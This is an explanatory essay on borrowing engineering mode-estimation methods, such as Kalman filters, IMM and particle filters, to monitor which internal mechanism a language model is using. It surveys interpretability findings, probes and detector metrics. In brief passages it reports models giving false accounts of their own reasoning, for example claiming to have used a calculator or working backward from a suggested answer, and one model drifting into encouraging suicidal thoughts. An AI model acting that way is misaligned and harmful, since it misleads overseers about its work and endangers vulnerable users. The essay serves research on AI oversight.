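# Estimating which internal mode a language model is in before trusting its output

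## What a mode is, in a machine and in a language model

A mode is one of a small number of distinct ways a system can operate, and mode estimation means working out which one it is in from indirect and noisy measurements. Engineers do this for spacecraft and chemical plants, where a stuck valve or a failing pump may show only as a slight drift in pressure. *Mode Estimation of Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* (Hofbaur and Williams, 2002) treats the problem for machines that combine switches with smoothly varying quantities. A large language model may also have distinct modes. If it does, users might be able to learn which one produced a given answer from a mode estimator, a procedure that turns measurements into a probability for each mode.

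A simple sum shows why that would be useful. Suppose two language models are each given 36 + 59 and each print 95. The first calculated the total, while the second reproduced an answer that occurred many times in its training text. Both answers are correct, but the first deserves more trust, because the model that calculated it will probably get the next sum right too. The second model will get the next sum right only if that sum also occurred in its training text.

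Real models don't separate recall from calculation so neatly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, and another found its last digit using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit additions (6 and 9 give a number ending in 5), so recall was part of the calculation. A model can also fall between rote recall and following a general rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training can leave a model with good local arithmetic but no rule-like procedure for extending addition beyond its training range. Tests inside that range would not reveal the gap.

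### Tokens, activations and traces

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs one new token. That token is added to the sequence before the model runs again. In each run, the sequence passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information within each position. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand, called activations.

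The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of training as a set of learned algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not know which algorithms it produced.

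Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. A trace is the text of one such attempt at a problem, together with the activations recorded along it. The text is not a transcript of the model's computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the pathways they had traced did not work that way. Similarly, in the counting tasks of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 wrong traces contained no visible reasoning that could lead to the number returned. Of 80 correct answers on lists longer than the models could normally count, 30 came with no written-out count.

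### A heated room

Engineers describe a machine with modes as a hybrid system: a discrete mode together with continuous quantities that evolve by rules specific to that mode. A room with a thermostat is a small example. The heater is either on or off, and that is the mode. The temperature is the continuous quantity. Say it is 5 °C outside, the room loses one hundredth of the difference between indoors and outdoors each minute, and a running heater adds 0.4 degrees a minute. If *x* is the temperature now, the temperature a minute later is:

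- heater off: *x* − 0.01(*x* − 5)
- heater on: *x* − 0.01(*x* − 5) + 0.4

If a thermostat starts the heater below 19 °C and stops it above 21 °C, a room at 20 °C can be in either mode, depending on which threshold it crossed last. One reading of 20 °C is therefore not enough to tell whether the heater is on. A few readings in a row usually are, because at 20 °C the room warms by 0.25 degrees a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.15 with it off.

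A mode is one of a small number of ways a system can operate, each with its own rule for what happens next. Two rooms can both be at 20 °C, or two models can both print 95, and still differ in what they do next because they are in different modes. In a language model, the activations correspond to the temperature, and the mode is the rule that currently governs how they change.

A language model differs from the heater in three ways. First, nobody wrote a list of the model's modes, whereas the heater's builder knows it has two. Second, a thermometer is noisy, but anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can copy its activations exactly, so the uncertainty is about how to interpret them. Third, several mechanisms can run in a language model at once, while a heater is either on or off. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the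 state containing Dallas, it reached the answer through Texas while a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a model that had memorised false sums such as 42 + 58 = 137. The model still computed the correct total internally, and the circuits for recall and calculation overlapped heavily. In such cases, "the model was in recall mode" means that recall determined the output, not that it was the only mechanism running.

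The thermostat switches the heater, but a language model has no separate part for this job. Its weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so the input and the text so far have to determine the mode. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to add four numbers, but to print a fixed code instead of the total whenever the last two numbers were one of ten particular pairs. On new sums containing those pairs, the model sometimes printed the code and sometimes the correct total. Swapping the first two numbers, which doesn't change the total, sometimes switched the model from one behaviour to the other. Chatbots also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text, and that text can lead to a different mode.

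### Three time scales

Researchers apply the word "mode", and near-synonyms such as "regime" and "policy state", to things that last for very different lengths of time.

The shortest period is the processing of a single token, where the mode is the algorithm that computes the answer. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, according to tracing by Lindsey and colleagues. Asked for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing showed no sign of any calculation, only a guess, though the method can miss computations. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a given set of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) argues that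 different examples of one task may run on different circuits. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), finding circuits by hand takes a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is impractical for checking a deployed model's answers, so there is interest in estimates that take less work.

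The mode at each sentence of a trace is the kind of work the model is doing there. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorts sentences into eight functions, including plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management and self-checking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) finds that analysis and exploration typically decline as the trace goes on, execution dominates the middle, and verification increases towards the end. Models trained for reasoning also alternate between exploring and checking.

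Those labels come from the text. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, inferred theirs from the activations at the end of each sentence. They fitted a model in which a hidden discrete state governs how the activations change from one sentence to the next. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) had earlier used a model of the same family to describe reasoning. In the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues tested, the state stayed the same from one sentence to the next 77 to 82% of the time on average, which implies that a state lasted roughly four to six sentences.

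A model's text and activations can indicate different modes, and the main concern is rationalising. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that someone had already worked out the answer as 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it had reached by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Anyone classifying that step by its wording would call it active computation.

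At the longest scale, a mode is a disposition that persists through a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three openly available models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. They then took the direction in activation space from those characters to the model's ordinary helpful manner. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the ordinary end of this axis, while emotional disclosures and pressure on the models to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, the model drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The axis is continuous, so anyone who wants to divide it into two modes, "Assistant" and "something else", has to choose a cutoff.

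Modes at smaller scales occur within modes at larger ones. At a single token, a model can be in its ordinary disposition, checking its work, and reciting a memorised digit. Estimating the mode at one scale therefore does not determine the modes at the others.

### A right answer from a bad mode

Whether an answer is correct does not reliably show which mode a model is in. A model can drop a minus sign while actually working through a calculation, or reach the right answer by guessing.

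In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 very hard physics questions, and separately labelled whether the final answer was correct and where the first error in the reasoning occurred. In 130 traces, the answer was right and the reasoning was free of error. In 83, the answer was wrong. The remaining 24 reached the right answer despite a genuine error in the reasoning, which can happen when a model has memorised the item, makes a lucky guess or makes mistakes that cancel out. These 24 are about one in six of the correct answers, but that share is uncertain because 16 of the labels rest on the lead author's ruling. Small models may do much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed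 reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, though it used easier questions and a different scoring method.

A false step is a symptom of a mode rather than a mode itself, but it is a better symptom than the final answer. To test whether their states reflected only correctness, Harrasse and colleagues kept just the problems that both a reasoning model and its untuned counterpart had solved. The two models' states were still organised differently, so the states reflect more than whether an answer is right.

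### Scoring a detector

We can also use the physics traces to define the usual measures. The simplest detector of bad reasoning ignores the reasoning itself and flags any trace whose final answer doesn't match the answer key.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains an error | 83 | 24 | 107 |
| Reasoning contains no error | 0 | 130 | 130 |

Recall is the share of true cases that a detector catches, here 83 of 107, or 78%. The false-alarm rate is the share of responses with nothing wrong that the detector flags, here 0 of 130. If it had flagged 13 of them, the rate would be 10% per response. A rate of 10% per token would mean near-constant alarms, because a response can run to thousands of tokens.

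Most detectors give a score, and their users choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lazy detector's AUROC is (83 + 12)/107, or 0.89. That looks excellent, but its recall is zero on the 24 traces with a right answer and bad reasoning, which are the ones people would want a detector for.

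Yeadon and colleagues found something similar when they asked eight language models to find the errors. Supplying the certified correct answer raised the models' recall by 30 percentage points on traces with wrong answers, but brought no detectable improvement on the 24.

Detectors that read activations can have the same problem. The most common kind is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, and what it detects depends on the label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, before the model wrote any tokens. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. A probe like this may detect only how hard the task is.

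Kirin tested that explanation in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). His probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles and reached 0.76, but on a further set of questions, the model's confidence in its own tokens, together with simple facts about the question, predicted success about as well as the probe did. Difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance, since it scored a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time. Even so, the probe was forecasting correctness, and such forecasts do not always carry over between kinds of task. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions stayed near chance on school mathematics.

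Training a probe to recognise a mode requires examples labelled by mode, which are hard to get. Huang and colleagues had such examples only because they had trained their model to use recall and made it print a code that no addition could produce.

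## How engineers estimate the hidden mode of a machine

Engineers rarely have labelled examples of every fault, because most faults are rare and some have never happened. They work instead from a description of the machine. For each mode, they write equations that predict the next measurement, then compare the predictions with the sensor readings. They raise or lower each mode's probability according to how accurate its predictions were.

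Williams, Hofbaur and Jones developed their version of this method after NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low because ground software reported the effect of small thruster firings in the wrong unit, and the errors added up over months. Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engine about 40 metres above the surface, after its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown. Hofbaur and Williams write that the symptoms of a failure are often hidden in the noise until its effects are catastrophic.

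Older diagnosis software was poorly suited to such faults. Livingstone, a program that flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, tracked modes but not continuous quantities. *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke and colleagues, 2004) explains that such programs rely on monitors to turn each sensor reading into a discrete value, typically once the reading has settled. These programs generally miss brief events and would not detect a slow drift within the normal range.

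The main example of Williams, Hofbaur and Jones is a sealed chamber where plants grow as part of a life-support system. Valves feed the plants carbon dioxide, and crew members sometimes go in to work. Large injections of gas are unsafe while someone is inside, and the sensors that record people entering can fail. A person's breathing also adds a little carbon dioxide, so "crew present" and "crew absent" are modes with nearly the same equations. The difference is too small to see in one noisy reading, but over many readings with someone inside, the equations for an empty chamber consistently predict slightly too little carbon dioxide.

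### Updating the probability of a fault

The simplest mode estimator uses a hidden Markov model, which leaves out the continuous quantities. The model consists of a list of modes, the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode in one step, and the likelihood of each possible measurement in each mode. "Markov" means that the next mode depends only on the current one.

The estimator holds a belief, *b*, which is one probability per mode. At every step it first allows for the possibility that the machine has changed mode, and then takes account of the new measurement:

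- predict: *b*⁻(*j*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i* → *j*) · *b*(*i*)
- update: *b*(*j*) = *L*(*j*) · *b*⁻(*j*) / Σₘ *L*(*m*) · *b*⁻(*m*)

Here *P*(*i* → *j*) is the probability of moving from mode *i* to mode *j*, and *L*(*j*) is the likelihood of the measurement if the machine is in mode *j*. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a pump is either healthy or faulty. The probability that it is faulty at the start is 0.01, a healthy pump has a 0.01 chance of failing at each step, and a faulty pump stays faulty. Each reading is three times as likely if the pump is faulty as if it is healthy.

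| Step | Fault probability after predicting | Fault probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.411 | 0.68 |

In the first step, the predicted probability of a fault is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. The reading then triples the odds, from 0.0199 : 0.9801 to 0.0597 : 0.9801, which is a probability of about 0.06. No single reading is strong evidence, but after four of them a fault is more likely than not.

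The result depends heavily on how rare the engineers think the fault is. If both the starting probability of a fault and the chance of failure per step were 1 in 100,000, the estimated probability of a fault would take ten steps of the same readings to rise above one half.

The chance of failure also keeps the estimator from becoming too sure that the machine is healthy. If every reading were three times as likely under the healthy mode as under the faulty one, the fault probability would settle near 0.005. Without that chance of failure, it would shrink towards zero, and the estimator would then need a long run of readings to recognise a real fault. Shimkin's *Multi-Model State Estimation* (2009) mentions the cruder fix of stopping any mode's probability from falling below a set minimum.

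### Where the likelihoods come from

In a hybrid system, the likelihoods come from Kalman filters. A Kalman filter tracks a continuous quantity by predicting its next value, comparing the prediction with a measurement, and moving its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. It is called a filter because it uses only the measurements received so far. A smoother also uses later measurements, so it can reconstruct what happened but cannot raise an alarm in real time.

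Take the heated room again, but let someone switch the heater by hand. The room's next temperature is 0.99*x* + *c*, where *c* is 0.05 with the heater off and 0.45 with it on. Each mode gets its own Kalman filter, which stores an estimate *x* and a variance *V* for the uncertainty of that estimate. When the thermometer reads *y*, each filter computes:

- predicted temperature: *x*⁻ = 0.99*x* + *c*
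- variance of the prediction: *V*⁻ = 0.99²*V* + *Q*
- residual: *r* = *y* − *x*⁻
- variance of the residual: *S* = *V*⁻ + *R*
- corrected temperature: *x* = *x*⁻ + (*V*⁻/*S*) · *r*
- corrected variance: *V* = (1 − *V*⁻/*S*) · *V*⁻

*Q* is the variance of disturbances such as draughts, and *R* is the variance of the thermometer's errors. The residual is the part of the reading that the filter failed to predict. If the disturbances and errors follow a bell curve, so does the residual, and the likelihood of the reading is:

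*L* = exp(−*r*² / 2*S*) / √(2π*S*)

With several sensors, *r* becomes a list of numbers and *S* a matrix, and the formula becomes *L* = exp(−½ *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*) / √det(2π*S*).

In this example, both filters start at 20 °C, the two modes are equally likely before the reading, and *S* is 0.04, so residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The "off" filter predicts 19.85 °C and the "on" filter predicts 20.25 °C. The thermometer reads 20.15 °C, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the "off" prediction and 0.5 from the "on" prediction. The reading is therefore exp(1.125 − 0.125), or about 2.7, times as likely with the heater on as with it off. The probability that the heater is on rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

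Each filter then corrects its temperature estimate. If half of *S* comes from the prediction and half from the thermometer, the estimate moves halfway to the reading, so the "off" filter ends at 20.00 °C and the "on" filter at 20.20 °C.

Some implementations drop the square root from the likelihood. *Mode Set Focused Hybrid Estimation* (Rienmüller, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2013) does this, which keeps *L* at or below 1 and helps make the search efficient. But the square root penalises vague predictions, so without it a mode with a large *S* can fit almost any reading with no penalty.

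### Switches that depend on the continuous state

So far the chance of a switch has been a fixed number, but a thermostat's chance of starting the heater depends on how cold the room is. Hofbaur and Williams handle this with guards, which are conditions on continuous quantities such as temperature. These conditions determine which transition probabilities apply. They call a machine modeled this way a probabilistic hybrid automaton. Large systems consist of many such automata, one per component, linked through shared quantities such as flows and pressures.

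*A Combined Stochastic and Greedy Hybrid Estimation Capability for Concurrent Hybrid Models* (Blackmore, Funiak and Williams, 2006) illustrates guards with a simulated two-part robot that swings from a bar. At each step, the robot has a 0.01 chance of catching a ball if it has swung more than 0.55 radians to one side, and no chance otherwise.

The angle is uncertain, so the estimator averages over its possible values. If the Kalman filter estimates the angle at 0.50 radians with a standard deviation of 0.05, there is a 16% chance the robot is past the threshold. The transition probability is then 0.16 × 0.01, or 0.0016. Blackmore and colleagues also allow transition probabilities that vary smoothly, such as when a component becomes steadily more likely to fail as it heats up.

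Guards make the problem harder because an error in the estimated temperature now causes an error in the estimated mode, and vice versa. Some diagnosis methods avoid guards. In *Hybrid Systems Diagnosis*, McIlraith, Biswas and colleagues studied a free-flying NASA camera with 12 thrusters and assumed that, in normal operation, it changes mode only when its controller orders it to. That assumption works for a machine with a logged command for every switch, but it would be a poor one for a language model, whose mode depends on the input and the text so far.

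### Too many histories

For the pump, the estimator needed only the current probability of each mode. An estimator for a hybrid system needs more, because the system's continuous state depends on every mode it has been in. Suppose the heater is off now and the room was at 20 °C ten minutes ago. If the heater was off the whole time, the room is at 18.6 °C. If it was on for the first nine minutes, the room is at 22.0 °C. The heater is off now in both cases, but the next temperature reading should be very different.

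An exact estimator therefore runs a separate Kalman filter for every possible sequence of modes. After each reading, the new probability of a sequence is proportional to its old probability, times the probability of its latest transition, times the likelihood of the reading. Each update is easy to compute, but there are soon too many sequences to track. A machine with 5 modes has 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, possible sequences after 20 steps. Blackmore and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so an exact method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

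Practical estimators keep a small number of histories. They differ in how they choose them.

#### Keeping the most promising histories

Hofbaur and Williams keep the *k* most probable histories and delete the rest. To find them, their program assigns a mode to one component at a time and always extends the most promising partial assignment, so it doesn't have to score every combination of component modes. This makes estimation feasible for very large machines, and Blackmore and colleagues report uses on systems with up to 450,000 modes.

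The danger is that the true history gets deleted early. In the swinging robot, the motor has a 0.0005 chance of failing at each step. Blackmore and colleagues work through one step with *k* = 2, starting from a healthy robot without a ball:

| New mode | Transition probability | Likelihood score of reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ball, motor working | 0.99 × 0.9995 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ball, motor working | 0.01 × 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
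| No ball, motor failed | 0.99 × 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Ball, motor failed | 0.01 × 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 |

The program keeps the top two rows and deletes both failure rows, even though the row with a failed motor and no ball predicted the reading best. If the motor has just failed, the program can still propose a failure at a later step. But that later failure would start from the wrong position and speed, so it might not fit the readings either.

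#### Merging histories

The Interacting Multiple Model algorithm, or IMM, merges histories instead of deleting them. It keeps exactly one Kalman filter per mode. Before each step, it gives every filter a new starting point, which is a weighted average of all the filters' latest estimates. For the filter of mode *j*, the weight on the estimate from mode *i* is the probability that the machine was in *i* a moment ago, given that it is in *j* now:

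*w*(*i* | *j*) = *P*(*i* → *j*) · *b*(*i*) / Σₘ *P*(*m* → *j*) · *b*(*m*)

In the room, the "on" filter ended at 20.20 °C with probability 0.73 and the "off" filter at 20.00 °C with probability 0.27. If someone flips the switch with probability 0.1 each minute, the "off" filter starts its next step at 20.05 °C, because a heater that is off now has a 23% chance of having been on before. The "on" filter starts at 20.19 °C. Each filter then predicts and corrects as usual.

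A machine with 5 modes needs 5 filters, however long it runs. The method loses detail about the past because it merges two different histories that could explain the readings into a single average, which may match neither. Shimkin also describes a version that tracks the previous mode as well as the current one, and so needs 25 filters for 5 modes.

IMM has had more practical use than most methods in this field. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, in *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking for Air Traffic Control*, recount that colleagues at first judged the research esoteric. The early work modelled an aircraft with four modes: steady motion, changing speed, turning left and turning right. A tracking system based on this work now runs in 43 member states of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. These modes are a favourable case, though, because aircraft turn often and a turn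 soon shows up on radar.

#### Sampling histories at random

A particle filter represents the belief with a set of simulated machines, called particles. Dearden and colleagues describe three steps. The program first moves every particle forward at random according to the machine's equations and transition probabilities. It then weights each particle by how well it predicted the new reading. Finally, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy the particles that predicted well and drop the rest. The share of particles in a mode is the estimated probability of that mode.

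Particle filtering works with almost any equations, but it can miss rare faults. With 100 particles and a 0.0005 chance of failure per step, there is about a 5% chance that at least one particle enters the fault at a given step. If none does, the estimated probability of the fault is zero, regardless of the readings.

Dearden and colleagues saw this in a simulated rover. One wheel jammed against a rock at step 17 and later came free, and the gear on another wheel broke at step 30. With few particles, the standard filter's most likely mode was "normal" throughout. It needed 100,000 particles to follow the faults, and even then it lagged slightly.

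One remedy is to send more particles to the modes that would be most harmful to miss. *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, by Thrun, Langford and Verma, gives the example of a Space Shuttle engine failure, which is worth tracking even when it is very unlikely. Their filter distributes particles in proportion to probability times risk, and it caught the rover's faults with as few as 100 particles. The data were simulated and the researchers set the risk values by hand, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well it would work with poorly chosen values. The share of particles in a fault mode also no longer equals its probability, so the risk has to be divided out to recover the probability.

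Another remedy is to sample only the modes and let a Kalman filter handle the continuous quantities for each sampled history. This needs far fewer particles. Blackmore and colleagues compared this method with keeping the *k* best histories, using the swinging robot and 20 random sequences of readings per setting. The task was hard because, over ten steps, a failed motor changed the robot's path by less than the standard deviation of the sensor noise.

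When switches were rare, a few histories held nearly all the probability, and keeping the *k* most probable ones worked better than random sampling. In a single run with 100 histories, this method found the motor failure after a delay, while sampling never found it. Blackmore and colleagues then made the ball lighter and raised the chance of catching it to 0.5. This made many histories, with the ball caught at different moments, about equally plausible. These histories filled the top *k*, leaving out those with the failure. Random sampling did better here because it sometimes picked a history with the failure. A mixture of the two methods came close to the better one in each case, with at most 1.5 times the running time.

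### A satellite with saturated wheels

Rienmüller and colleagues compared four estimators on a simulated satellite that turns by spinning three reaction wheels. A wheel that has reached its speed limit, or saturated, can no longer help turn the satellite. The satellite had eight modes, one for each combination of working and saturated wheels. They tested each estimator on 15 runs of 130 steps.

Two of the four estimators were IMM and the method of Hofbaur and Williams, which here kept the three best histories. A third, HyDiag, uses consistency checks instead of a bank of filters. In the heated room, one such check subtracts 0.99 times the current temperature from the next one. The result is always 0.05 with the heater off and 0.45 with it on, whatever the temperature, so a value near 0.45 rules out "off" without any estimate of how warm the room is. The fourth estimator, the paper's own,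 uses these checks to guide the search for the best histories. If the readings contradict the current mode, it sets the probability of staying in that mode to zero and redistributes that probability among the other modes.

| Estimator | Steps with the correct mode | Kalman filter runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best histories guided by checks | 97.95% | 4.2 |
| IMM | 96.6% | 8 |
| Consistency checks (HyDiag) | 91.5% | 1 |
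| Best histories alone | 87.9% | 5.05 |

The methods make different kinds of error, which the percentages don't show. In the run that Rienmüller and colleagues show in detail, one wheel saturates at step 192. The method that keeps the best histories missed this completely. The satellite moves in much the same way with or without that wheel, and the estimator assigned staying in a mode three times the probability of any particular switch, so "all wheels working" remained the most probable mode. IMM detected the fault but had already raised several false alarms. HyDiag detected it late, because each check spans several readings and is only valid once all of them come from the new mode.

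The guided method led IMM by about 26 steps out of 1,950, which is too little to rank them on 15 runs, though it needed about half as many filters. It led the unguided version by nearly 200 steps. The unguided version did worst even though it had the equations for all eight modes, largely because its assumption about how often modes change outweighed weak evidence. The simulation followed the same equations that all four estimators used, an advantage they would not have on a real satellite.

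### What the method needs in advance

Every estimator in this section starts from four things: a list of modes, a dynamic model of each mode, the probabilities of switching between modes, and a noise model. A language model provides some of the ingredients for these, but none of the four in usable form.

Engineers list a machine's possible modes using its design and their knowledge of how parts fail. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Leaving a mode out is a serious error because the update step divides all the probability among the listed modes, even when none of them predicts the readings well.

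**A dynamic model of each mode.** The satellite's equations follow from Newton's laws and a few measured quantities, and they describe its motion with six numbers. A language model's weights have one advantage over these equations, because they specify exactly how each activation follows from the input, but they form one huge rule that covers every mode. A mode estimator needs a simpler rule for each mode, which somebody has to find, and each rule must use far fewer numbers than the thousands that a layer computes for each token.

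Engineers can estimate transition probabilities from failure records, but Rienmüller and colleagues call this tedious even for machines, and they used a single ratio instead. For a language model, we know the exact probability of each next token but not the probability that a token will move the model into another mode. That probability presumably depends on the activations and the text, so a fixed table may not be enough, and the estimator may need something like guards.

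Engineers can model a thermometer's noise by testing it against a better thermometer. A language model's activations can be read exactly, so the noise is whatever a simplified rule fails to predict about them. This remainder may not follow a bell curve or be independent from one token to the next.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the readings are independent. The pump's fault probability reached 0.68 because the estimator counted four readings as four separate pieces of evidence. If the last three had merely repeated the first, the correct probability would have been about 0.09. Neighbouring tokens in a trace share most of their context, so an estimator that treats each token as independent could produce a very confident estimate from very little evidence.

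## Whether a language model uses different algorithms on different inputs

One way to start listing a language model's modes is to take many examples of a task, identify which parts of the model produced each answer, and check whether the examples fall into groups. Rai and colleagues tried this after finding that the standard method for locating circuits can hide such groups.

### How researchers find a circuit

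The standard method treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the MLP layers and the attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), and the edges are the paths that carry one node's output to another. The graph for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has roughly a million edges.

For each example, researchers write a second prompt, called a counterfactual, that has a different answer. For "10 + 50 =", it could be "20 + 50 =". For each edge, they estimate how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if that edge carried its activations from the counterfactual prompt instead. This estimate is the edge's attribution score for that example. They average each edge's scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked edges as the circuit.

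To check a circuit, they run the model with only those edges intact. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let *m* be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(no edges)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(no edges))

If *m* is 4 for the full model, −1 with every edge replaced and 3.6 for the circuit, then *f* is 4.6/5, or 0.92. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model, 0 if it matches the model with every edge replaced, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

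Averaging scores across examples hides groups of examples that rely on different edges. If half the examples depend on edge A and the other half on edge B, each edge's average is half its score on the examples that depend on it, which is probably still high enough to put both in the circuit. An edge that matters in only one example in fifty will probably be left out, although a rare mechanism may be the most important one for a monitor to detect.

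Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model has to remember which things belong together. For example, it reads which object is in which box, then names the object in one of them. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for each task alone and for an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the edges each time.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
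|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It is mostly a combination of the two, with 15% of its edges found only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

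### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues next looked for different mechanisms within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs across three models. They counted a failure only when the drop in faithfulness was larger than sampling noise could explain.

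| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient ("John gave an apple to") | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two numbers, but the circuit for two did not work for three, possibly because longer sums need extra parts. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

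The differences between the algorithms a model uses on different inputs are often gradual. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first items and only 0.27 on eighth items. But circuits for neighbouring positions shared most of their edges, and the overlap shrank steadily with distance, with no obvious point where one mechanism replaced another.

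### Grouping the inputs

Rai and colleagues then tried to find the groups without labels showing which variant each example came from. For each example, they listed the edges that make up 99% of the total attribution. They compressed each list to 20 numbers, clustered examples with similar numbers, and then found a separate circuit for each cluster.

On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the program made seven clusters, none of which contained examples of both tasks. It also did well at separating variants of the same task in the seven pairs where each variant's circuit failed on the other variant. In those pairs, between 87 and 100% of examples were in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven for random splits.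 On the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits.

Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right, particularly since they had to specify the number of clusters for the within-task tests. The method would also need more work before it could estimate which mode a model is in. They leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster, and their faithfulness test requires a known answer and a matching counterfactual, which a monitor would not have for a user's question.

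### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Entity binding may change gradually along a list because models use several mechanisms whose strengths depend on position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model can look for:

- the fourth pair (the positional mechanism)
- the pair that contains Tim (the lexical mechanism)
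- the word "tea" itself, through a pointer that an earlier step has already found (the reflexive mechanism).

The reflexive mechanism is useful, though it sounds redundant, because attention only looks backwards. The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot store "tea" alongside "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs some other link back to the name.

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the model into another. Their second prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first prompt, just before the model retrieved its answer.

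| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Resulting answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

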